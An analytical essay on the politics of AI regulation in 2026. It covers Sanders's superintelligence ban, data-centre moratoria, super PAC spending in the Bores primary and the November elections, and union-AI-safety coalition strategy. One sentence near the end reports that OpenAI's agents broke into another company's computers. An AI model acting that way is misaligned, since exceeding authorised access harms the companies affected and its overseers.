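Bernie Sanders has come closer than any union to sharing the fears of AI safety campaigners. In February 2026 he met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose call for a ban on superintelligence goes well beyond what most effective altruists want.

In September Sanders and the progressive congressman Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain traits that might lead to it, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to the libertarian magazine Reason (*Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, November 2026). The bill has not become law.

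The September bill is much closer to what Yudkowsky has asked for than to anything in the AFL-CIO's letters, which were about employers and not about machines that escape control, though the February meeting doesn't prove that he inspired it. The bill also shares a problem with his proposals. A ban has to apply before superintelligence exists, so drafters must choose warning signs, and Reason objects that the chosen signs would cover models people already use. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI), as a priority for the next Congress. That ban would leave ordinary chatbots alone, but regulators would still have to decide how much help from AI makes a research project illegal.

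Some revolutionary socialists have also begun to repeat the warnings without mocking them. *Battle over AI Creates New Political Allies and Enemies* (2026), published in International Viewpoint, the magazine of a Trotskyist organisation, quotes Jacob Coxon's resignation statement at length and concludes that "we have a new movement to build". It puts Sanders and Elizabeth Warren on the same side as Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Steve Bannon, because all of them want to slow AI down or regulate it. That grouping is too broad to be much use in Congress, since Altman, for example, can support some regulation and still oppose a ban on his company's main goal.

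Sanders has also proposed a moratorium on building data centres. It appeals to people who live near proposed sites and worry about their electricity bills and water supply, and to people who fear superintelligence and want AI companies to have less computing power. The moratorium would slow the companies down without stopping them. Suppose they have data centres with 10 gigawatts of power and would add 5 gigawatts a year. After a two-year moratorium they would have 10 gigawatts instead of 20. But if better methods doubled what they could do with each gigawatt every year, they could still do four times as much as at the start. The moratorium would also block centres that store hospital records, not just those that train dangerous models.

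### Why unions disagree about data centres

The moratorium also divides the unions whose support Sanders needs. If a data centre takes 2,000 builders two years to construct and then employs 100 people, the building trades get 4,000 years of work at good wages, while a teacher who lives nearby gets none of that work and may pay more for electricity. This is why the building trades resist a moratorium, while the American Federation of Teachers and the professors' union AAUP help to fund the Guardrails Alliance, which belongs to the populist camp behind the moratorium campaign.

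This division is only approximate. The teachers' money goes into election campaigns, not directly into stopping data centres. The Iron Workers, whose members work in construction, were the first union to support SB 1047. Safety tests don't reduce their members' work, because a company needs as much steel to house a tested model as an untested one. A union can therefore reliably support one AI law and still firmly oppose another.

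Public opinion is less divided. Gage cites an Annenberg survey from June and July 2026 in which 61% of voters opposed a data centre near their home and 14% supported one. In the first three months of 2026, opponents blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion. Voters also sided against data centres in local ballot measures in November, almost 20 of them in Ohio. But people who oppose a data centre nearby may not want to stop AI development elsewhere.

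### Alex Bores and New York's 12th district

In June 2026 the AI industry and its critics spent heavily on a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state assembly member who had written the RAISE Act, New York's law on the most capable AI models. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs funded by venture capitalists and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, opposed him. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums if it doesn't coordinate with a candidate.

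These are the totals in the September edition of Gage's guide:

| Group | Where its money comes from | Spending on the race |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy | Anthropic and its staff, through the Public First network | $15.0 million for Bores |
| You Can Push Back | Chris Larsen, co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple | $3.4 million for Bores |
| Dream NYC | Staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street | $2.5 million for Bores |
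| Guardrails Alliance | Technology workers, unions and parents | $395,000 for Bores |
| Think Big | Leading the Future | $8.2 million against Bores |
| A separate super PAC | Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor | About $10 million for Micah Lasher |

Lasher beat Bores by 39% to 35%, although the groups that wanted stronger AI rules outspent the AI industry by 2.6 to 1. The ratio falls to about 1.2 to 1 if Bloomberg's money for Lasher is added to the industry's. Bloomberg gave no AI-related reason for backing Lasher, who had worked for him. Lasher had also worked for Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, who endorsed him.

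The result is weak evidence of what voters thought of AI. *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center* (Nichols, 2026), an article in The Nation, describes a contest that was also about experience, the Kennedy name and who would best resist Trump. Eight candidates ran, and those other than Lasher and Bores took about a quarter of the vote. Nobody can tell from a four-point gap whether Bores lost because of the industry's advertisements or because of Lasher's endorsements.

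The primary was not much of a partnership between unions and effective altruists either. Guardrails supplied less than 2% of the money spent to help Bores, while Anthropic's network supplied about 70%. Many socialists distrust Anthropic, and a candidate they might have liked depended on money from its network. Candidates further to the left won several other Democratic primaries in the city on the same day.

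Leading the Future may have spent its money well even if its advertisements changed few votes, because legislators in other states who are considering a safety bill now know that it could attract $8 million of opposing spending. That prospect is less likely to frighten them if somebody else is willing to spend more in response, as Anthropic's network did.

### Rewarding friends or punishing enemies

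By the general election in November, the industry's critics were trying two strategies. Public First, led by two former congressmen, a Democrat and a Republican, rewarded candidates in both parties who supported binding rules. The Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, a group run by Democratic campaigners, mostly attacked candidates whom the industry supported or who seemed friendly to it.

| | Public First | Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together |
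|---|---|---|
| Main funders | Anthropic, its chief executive and some of its researchers | Technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors |
| Method | Support candidates in both parties | Make the AI industry's money a liability |
| Results in November 2026 | All four Democrats won; four of five Republicans lost | All ten of their targets lost |

Gage counts eleven targets, but both populist groups attacked the Ohio Republican Jon Husted, so there were ten people.

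Reported funding totals changed quickly, and sources count different things. Gage put Anthropic's gift to Public First at $20 million in her September edition and $40 million in her 6 November edition. Constantin (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance*, reported on 19 June that Guardrails had about $5 million available and hoped to raise $15 million, but Gage's September figure for the group was $742,000. Leading the Future had disclosed $75.8 million by September and raised more than $140 million by 7 October. Some of these differences probably arise because pledges and nonprofit money don't appear in federal records immediately.

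According to federal records as of 6 November, super PACs concerned with AI spent $72.3 million, $27.9 million from the industry's side and $44.4 million from its critics. If those totals include the primaries, the critics spent almost half their money on Bores alone. Either way, the industry's critics are no longer always the poorer side, though much of their money comes from people who work in the industry.

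Guardrails tried to make up for having less money by issuing threats. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reported on 7 October that the group planned to spend $1.2 million against three candidates supported by Leading the Future. Two were Republicans, Aaron Flint in Montana and Jay Feely in Arizona. The third was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles whose opponent, Angela Gonzales-Torres, is a democratic socialist. On the same day, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reported that Guardrails Action had written to politicians demanding that they commit to safety regulations and threatening those who refused with "active, mobilized opposition".

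Spending an average of $400,000 per race can't match the advertising of a $140 million network. The threat works only if voters already dislike the AI industry enough that learning who paid for a candidate's advertisements hurts the candidate more than the advertisements help. The Senate race in South Carolina is some evidence of this. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her opponent, Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline" and won. Leading the Future had spent $3.2 million supporting Graham, according to federal records as of early November, or $4.8 million according to press reports. Technology workers have had an effect too. Curi reports that they pressured Brockman before he withdrew a $25 million donation from Leading the Future.

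### What a Democratic wave hides

Democrats gained more than 40 House seats in November, which makes it very hard to tell what any of this money achieved. Nine of the ten people whom Guardrails and Tomorrow Together attacked were Republicans. Of the nine candidates Public First supported, the four Democrats won and four of the five Republicans lost. A prediction based on party alone, that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose, would have been right about 17 of those 18 candidates. The exception was Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator from Nebraska, who won.

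Gomez is the most interesting of the targets, because a swing from Republicans to Democrats doesn't explain his loss to a socialist. But he is only one case, and anger at established politicians may have helped Gonzales-Torres even if no one had mentioned AI.

Comparing the targets with similar candidates whom nobody attacked would give better evidence. Suppose Republicans in comparable districts did 8 percentage points worse than in the previous election, and the nine targets did 10 points worse. The attacks might then account for 2 points, which would have changed the result only in races closer than that. Without such a comparison, a perfect record shows mainly that the groups chose beatable opponents in a good year.

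An exit poll found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. That is a high figure for a subject that barely featured in earlier elections, but it includes both voters worried about their electricity bills and voters worried about extinction. A newly elected Democrat could satisfy many of these voters by blocking a data centre, without ever voting on safety tests.

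The Democratic wave also makes Public First's decision to support Republicans look worse than it may be. Trump can veto laws until January 2029, and even after a gain on this scale, Democrats would still need Republican votes to reach the two-thirds of both houses required to override him. The state laws survived in 2025 partly because Blackburn and 17 Republican governors opposed the ban. If most of the Republicans who favour AI regulation lose their seats, the next attempt to override state laws may be harder to stop in a Congress that Republicans control. The populists' strategy would probably fail nearly everywhere in a Republican wave.

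Scott Wiener won the seat in Congress formerly held by Nancy Pelosi, who opposed SB 1047 in 2024. He will take office with a record that both unions and AI safety groups have supported.

### Britain and the European Union

British and European parties depend much less on super PACs than American parties do, and some have formal ties to unions. In April 2024 Britain's Trades Union Congress (TUC) published a draft law on AI at work. It would have required employers to consult workers before using AI for important decisions and given people the right to have a human review those decisions. Like the AFL-CIO, the TUC wrote mainly about employers. The Labour Party's manifesto that summer promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models, which is closer to what AI safety campaigners want. A year after taking office, Labour had not introduced a bill to do this.

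The European Union's AI Act of 2024 addresses concerns of both the left and effective altruists. Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, was one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators on the law. The act treats software that selects or manages workers as high-risk. It also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale dangers, including problems with keeping the models under human control. The Future of Life Institute had lobbied for the law to cover general-purpose models. European trade unions thought the act did too little for employees and wanted a separate law on algorithms at work.

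These are proposals and negotiations, not joint campaigns like the one for SB 1047, so they are weaker evidence of whether the two movements can trust each other, but they show that trust isn't always necessary. California divided AI among dozens of bills, which made it easy for Lofgren to criticize SB 1047 for what it left out. The European negotiators could deal with both a biased hiring program and an uncontrollable model in different chapters of the same law.

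## Ways to work together and their costs

A union and an AI safety group can help each other by writing separately to the same senator, or they can share staff, donors and a slogan. Closer cooperation gives each side more help but leaves it less free to make its own deals. It usually takes one of three forms.

The loosest form of cooperation is for each side to campaign separately for the same bill. In California in 2024, for example, actors and AI safety researchers backed SB 1047 for different reasons. A closer form is a negotiated package, in which each side promises to support the other's priority as well as its own. In the closest form, the two sides build one movement with one message, usually that a few companies have too much power.

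| Form | AI safety groups | The left |
|---|---|---|
| Separate campaigns for one bill | Gain votes they couldn't win alone, but can't stop a partner from leaving | Gains stronger rules without endorsing talk of extinction, but gets no promise of help with workplace laws |
| Negotiated package | Gain a partner that stays when the bill changes, but can't accept a deal on safety alone | Gains experts and donors for workers' protections, but can't accept a deal on jobs alone |
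| One movement | Gain members and organisers, but lose control of the message | Gains technical knowledge and money, but has to answer for a movement with ties to AI companies |

### A bill with two purposes

Suppose a bill has two parts. The first requires developers to submit their most capable models to independent testers and lets a regulator block any model that could help someone build a weapon or could escape its developer's control. The second requires employers to give six months' notice before they replace more than 50 workers with AI, and to negotiate the change with a union. A levy on the largest AI companies pays for the testers and for retraining.

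In a legislature of 100 members, 25 want only the limits on models, 20 want only the protections for workers, 15 want both and 40 want neither. As separate bills, the limits would get 40 votes and the protections 35, so both would fail. A bill combining them would pass with 60 votes if everyone who wants either part votes for it.

But a package can lose votes. Some of the 25 may be Republicans who fear engineered pandemics and dislike unions. If ten of them vote against the combined bill, it gets 50 votes and fails by one. The sponsors would have to weaken the second part until at least one of the ten supported the bill, and the unions would have to decide how much weakening they could accept.

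The bill's opponents could also try to split the partners by offering the 25 a weaker set of tests if they drop the protections for workers. AI safety groups running a separate campaign could accept this offer without breaking any promise, but in a package they would have to refuse it, so both sides need to agree beforehand on what neither will give up. A single movement could bring far more people to the legislature, but its negotiators might struggle to win support for any compromise from members who had joined to fight the companies.

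In *AI populism's warning shots*, Jasmine Sun (2026) imagines a much bigger package, a "grand bargain" that answers the public's main fears and redistributes the gains. Sun thinks the conflict over AI can't end peacefully without one, but admits to not knowing what it would contain. AI safety groups may first need to apologise for dismissing some of those fears. When Sun told people in the field in early 2025 about an interest in AI's effects on work, the reply was "I don't worry much about short-term harms."

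### The case for a popular alliance

Alex McCoy, who leads coalition-building on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that AI safety will never have as much power as the industry's money and influence "unless it is allied to constituencies who can lend their power together." Workers can strike and voters can remove politicians, but a few hundred researchers have little power to do either. A protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. McCoy expects protests about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres to draw bigger crowds. He calls these issues symptoms of the enormous power that unaccountable investors and executives are gathering.

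themayadecline, Zohran Mamdani's former campaign manager and now an adviser to the Guardrails Alliance, supports the same strategy. Because strong safety rules cut profits, AI companies will keep fighting them for decades after the first law passes, so AI safety campaigners need allies who have fought companies before. Laws against other harms, such as chatbots in schools or software that denies people health benefits, would cut profits too, so on this view they belong to the same fight.

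Strict rules don't always cut profits. In the earlier example of two racing companies, a fine for racing left both better off. But real companies have lobbied hard against much milder rules, so the campaign manager's assumption is sensible for anyone planning a campaign.

The claim that the two causes are one fight is weaker. A law that keeps chatbots out of schools might cost OpenAI a billion dollars without changing the risk of losing control of AI. The two causes share an opponent, which is a good reason to cooperate, but a campaigner who judges laws by how much they hurt AI companies could easily choose the wrong ones.

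*AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, an essay on the effective altruists' forum, draws a similar conclusion from the failure of SB 1047. The essay argues that moderation achieved nothing, because the companies fought even light rules. It recommends pairing AI safety people with experienced organisers, and describes a new coalition in Pittsburgh that includes an effective altruism group at Carnegie Mellon University, the Pitt Democrats and two unions with about 1,000 members each. The coalition, which wants a bilateral treaty on AI, is too small and new to show whether this approach works, but the unions did join a group that includes effective altruists.

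### Leicht's case against a movement

Shortly before Yudkowsky and Soares published their book in September 2025, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that a popular movement would do more harm than good. He expects most recruits to join because of jobs, inequality, the environment or a dislike of technology companies. Over time, he thinks, these causes would push extinction aside, partly because nobody can see the risk of extinction go down. Road safety campaigners, by contrast, can count deaths and use the count to decide when to move from seat belts to speed limits.

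He also expects it to demand bad policies. The best rules change as the technology does, but people who have marched for a demand tend to see any change as betrayal. A movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or a fixed limit on training computation, would already be asking for something unworkable. Politicians could meet a vague demand for "AI regulation" with a popular law that did nothing about catastrophic risk.

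Having nothing to count is a serious problem, and the alliance's supporters don't have a good answer to it. The problem of outdated demands seems easier to solve, because a movement can ask for a regulator with the power to block models and let it set the technical limits. Union members already do something similar when they vote to strike over pay and let negotiators settle the clauses.

Leicht also worries that donor funding would make a movement less credible. He thinks the Senate took opposition to the ban on state AI laws seriously in 2025 partly because the opposition looked spontaneous. If rich donors pay to build a movement, its opponents can dismiss even the people who would have protested anyway. A hostile newsletter, The Dossier, has since dismissed Humans First in this way. Its *Astroturf and EA Dollars* calls the group a vehicle of the "Effective Altruist (EA) left" that recruited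 conservatives as cover.

Leicht would prefer a variety of narrow groups that speak for particular people, and names Encode, the youth organisation that co-sponsored SB 1047, as a model. But narrow groups face the same attack. The student newspaper article that described a coordinated plot by effective altruists also traced Encode's funding. Encode's founder told Qureshi that it works on the principle that "if you do everything, you will win," so it isn't especially narrow either.

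A large movement also has to answer for people it can't control. On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old who had written about existential risk and posted in the online forum of PauseAI, a protest group. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer argues that organised politics gives angry people a safer outlet, and that decades of dire warnings about the climate haven't led to many attacks on oil executives. That is plausible, but a group of policy experts could still show more easily than a mass movement that an attacker had no connection to the group.

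The essay *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* offers a way to limit the damage. It separates "load-bearing" politics, such as licences and treaties, from "hobby politics", such as opinions on the Middle East, which make the movement less credible to people who disagree. Protections for workers are a hobby for an AI safety group campaigning alone, but they become load-bearing once a union's support for the bill depends on them. An AI safety group could therefore back the notice period in the two-part bill and still stay out of its partner's campaigns on housing or immigration.

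The left has its own reasons to keep some distance. In *The Siren Song of AI Safety*, Chen, policy director at the research institute Data & Society, advises people who care about AI's present harms to resist the "AI safety" label. Chen fears that it will produce a bureaucracy of audits that leaves companies free to keep taking people's data. If a company passes every test in the first part of the bill, a union may find it harder to argue that the company is still doing something wrong.

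### A deal that safety groups turned down

In 2026, Leicht found a real example of the drawbacks an alliance can have. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had published a draft of almost 300 pages called the Great American AI Act. It would have turned the most ambitious state rules on frontier AI into federal law, made them easier to enforce and strengthened the federal centre that evaluates models. In exchange, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development, as the industry had wanted for years.

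Prominent AI safety groups rejected the draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has links to the Public First network, ran advertisements against Trahan, including one showing a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht writes in *The Flood* that the groups expected a better offer later. They had also joined unions, child-safety campaigners and populists to defeat the ban on state laws, and most of those partners would never have given up state laws for narrow AI safety rules. Leicht worries that AI safety advocates will end up acting "like three labor unions in a trenchcoat".

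So an alliance has real drawbacks. AI safety groups turned down rules they might have accepted on their own, and some politicians may now be less willing to offer them a compromise. This is weaker evidence that the alliance sacrificed progress on existential risk, because Leicht himself doubts that the draft would have passed, and overriding the states could have undone some of the laws that AI safety groups had backed.

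Their bet on a better offer also looks reasonable so far. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* reported in December that Trahan's latest proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would let the government block dangerous models without overriding stronger state laws. However, the act would set no binding federal safety standards, and Congress hasn't passed it. The unions at least learned that their partners were willing to refuse a tempting deal that left unions out.

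### Why extinction comes last and still worries most people

Both sides of the argument over a movement appeal to public opinion, and the polls seem to disagree. In a 2025 Seismic poll cited by Transformer, existential risk came last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. Yet a Quinnipiac poll in September 2026 found that 38% of Americans were very concerned, and another 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI could threaten human survival. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) includes that result in a comparison of recent surveys.

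Both results can be right, because a worry that comes last on a list of the most common or most pressing ones can still be widespread. Suppose that out of 100 people, 90 worry about jobs, 85 about surveillance, 80 about children and 73 about extinction. Extinction comes last even though almost three-quarters of them worry about it. People can hold several fears at once, as Hoes and Gilardi found when headlines about extinction did not reduce concern about present harms.

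The wording probably matters too. Quinnipiac asked whether AI could "potentially" threaten survival, and people can easily be somewhat concerned about a possibility. The Seismic poll was also taken before the warnings of September 2026 made the news.

The risks people worry about most are a better guide to what will bring them to a meeting than to which laws they will tolerate. For laws, the better guide is how many people worry about a risk at all. A nurse who worries mostly about her job might support the two-part bill, including its limits on dangerous models, but she might not notice if a committee removed those limits. This supports McCoy's view of how to recruit people and Leicht's view of what could be lost afterwards.

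### Could AI become a partisan cause?

Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that some activists want to copy the climate movement and build broad public appeal. The American record on climate is also a warning, because the issue became partisan. In 2008 both presidential candidates promised to cap carbon emissions, but the following year only eight House Republicans voted for a bill to do so. Democrats passed a large climate law in 2022 without any Republican votes. Republicans repealed much of it in 2025, in the same budget bill from which the Senate removed the ban on state AI laws.

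A party can therefore pass a law alone, but its opponents may undo it a few years later. Such reversals are bad for the climate, but they could be worse with AI, because two years without limits might be long enough for a company to build the system that the limits were meant to prevent.

*The current AI strategic landscape*, an essay on the effective altruists' forum by a veteran of campaigns for economic equality and lower emissions, describes experts and the public opposing companies and the government, as they did over the climate. It calls progress in such a contest slow at best. The campaigner expects "a lot of trouble" if AI divides the left from the right and thinks this is almost inevitably happening, but has no interest in pretending to be a conservative.

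Americans' views on AI differ by party, but the size of the gap varies between surveys. In a Pew survey from June 2026, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI, a gap of seven points. Roser adds that only about one in ten in either party were more excited than concerned. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a 24-point gap between the parties, with 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans calling the risks very serious.

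YouGov asked about strong fears and Pew about the balance between fear and excitement, so the parties could lean the same way but differ in how strongly. YouGov also ran its poll on 18–21 September, just after Donald Trump had called the danger a hoax, which may have swayed some Republicans. YouGov polls people who sign up for its panel, and Roser distrusts that method enough to leave out polls that use it. Pollsters would need to repeat the same question for some time to show whether the gap is growing.

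Republicans still want AI to slow down. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of Americans, including majorities of both parties, told an AP-NORC poll in October that AI was developing too fast. Voters therefore seem less divided on this than political campaigners are.

The campaigners disagree directly over strategy. According to Gage, the AI populists want to make the Democrats the party that stands up to the industry, while the AI safety camp thinks both parties have to take up the issue. A successful populist campaign could give Republicans a reason to oppose rules they might otherwise have supported. One reader replied to Transformer that a purely left-wing movement won't persuade a right-wing administration, and suggested appealing to conservatives' own values by talking about mass unemployment and permanent dependence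 on government payments.

Separate campaigns suit this problem best. A conservative group can tell churches that AI threatens families, and a union can tell its members that it threatens their bargaining power, without either having to endorse the other's message. Leicht makes much the same argument for a wider range of AI safety organisations, since most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. A single movement would find this hardest, because its message has to suit all its members.

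### Could unrest over jobs win an international ban?

In *Automation and its Discontents*, published in the journal Philosophy of AI, Sterri and Skjelbred (2025) propose a much larger role for workers. They respond to a suggestion by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne that it might be better to let AI accidents happen and use them to win a ban on dangerous research. Sterri and Skjelbred object that a useful accident has to be frightening without being fatal, and that one may never happen. They would rather use anger about lost jobs. If AI replaced workers quickly in many countries, they argue, labour movements could coordinate across borders and force governments to sign and enforce a ban on frontier research.

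The proposal depends on jobs being lost suddenly. Sterri and Skjelbred concede that if the losses were gradual, employers could calm discontent with small concessions, and workers might blame themselves for failing to retrain. They conclude that campaigners might have to support faster automation for now and oppose policies that soften its effects, including labour protections and a basic income, writing that "workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion".

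They call such strategies "ethically dubious" but defend this one by arguing that society generally lets companies replace workers with machines. That doesn't obviously justify an ally opposing workers' redundancy pay in the hope that losing their jobs will make them angry. The plan would also be hard to keep secret. Sterri and Skjelbred imagine some AI safety people speeding up automation while others organise its victims, and they admit that the plan might defeat itself if it became known. A union that discovered it would have good reason to end the alliance.

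Mass unemployment could also make a catastrophe more likely. Sterri and Skjelbred mention authoritarian governments, war and skilled, resentful people who might misuse AI. The ban could come too late if AI becomes dangerous before it replaces many workers. They reply that investors will pay for better models only if earlier ones earn money in ordinary businesses, so the job losses should come first. But OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's computers by July 2026, long before any international revolt by workers.

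Part of the proposal can be kept without the cruelty. Losing a job is easier to imagine than extinction, and unions have members in many countries. Sterri and Skjelbred accept that the expectation of job losses might be enough to mobilise people, which undermines their reason for letting workers suffer first. Hollywood's actors went on strike in 2023 largely over what AI might do to them, and then supported SB 1047. A union with good redundancy terms can still campaign for limits on frontier models, and will probably have more money for the campaign.

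### What would break an alliance

A ban that ignored jobs would quickly lose the unions' support. If Congress prohibited models more capable than today's best, the risk of losing control of AI would grow more slowly, but employers could keep replacing people with the models they already had. Union members who had campaigned for the ban would have gained nothing at work, and would be right to ask why their leaders had agreed to it.

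AI safety groups would leave the alliance over the opposite deal. An AI company that expected to make $50 billion from its next model might offer a $20 billion fund for displaced workers if the unions stopped supporting safety tests, and still be $30 billion better off. Judged only by pay, the fund could be an excellent deal for the workers, but the company could then release the model without anyone checking whether it might escape control.

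Each side can make these betrayals harder by putting both parts in one bill, adding a clause that cancels each part if the other is repealed, and making the fund depend on the tests. None of this helps if a partner's members were never willing to make sacrifices for the other half. Construction workers who want to build data centres, for example, will not give up that work for a safety bill, so it would be better to leave a moratorium out of the package than to discover their opposition during the final vote.

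Anthropic and its staff pay for a large part of the campaigning on AI safety. The company might like the testing rules in the two-part bill but object to the levy, and the groups it funds would then have to oppose either their biggest donor or their partners. Before anyone drafts the bill, a union could ask these groups to publish a list of their donors and to say in writing which parts of the bill they would defend if Anthropic objected.
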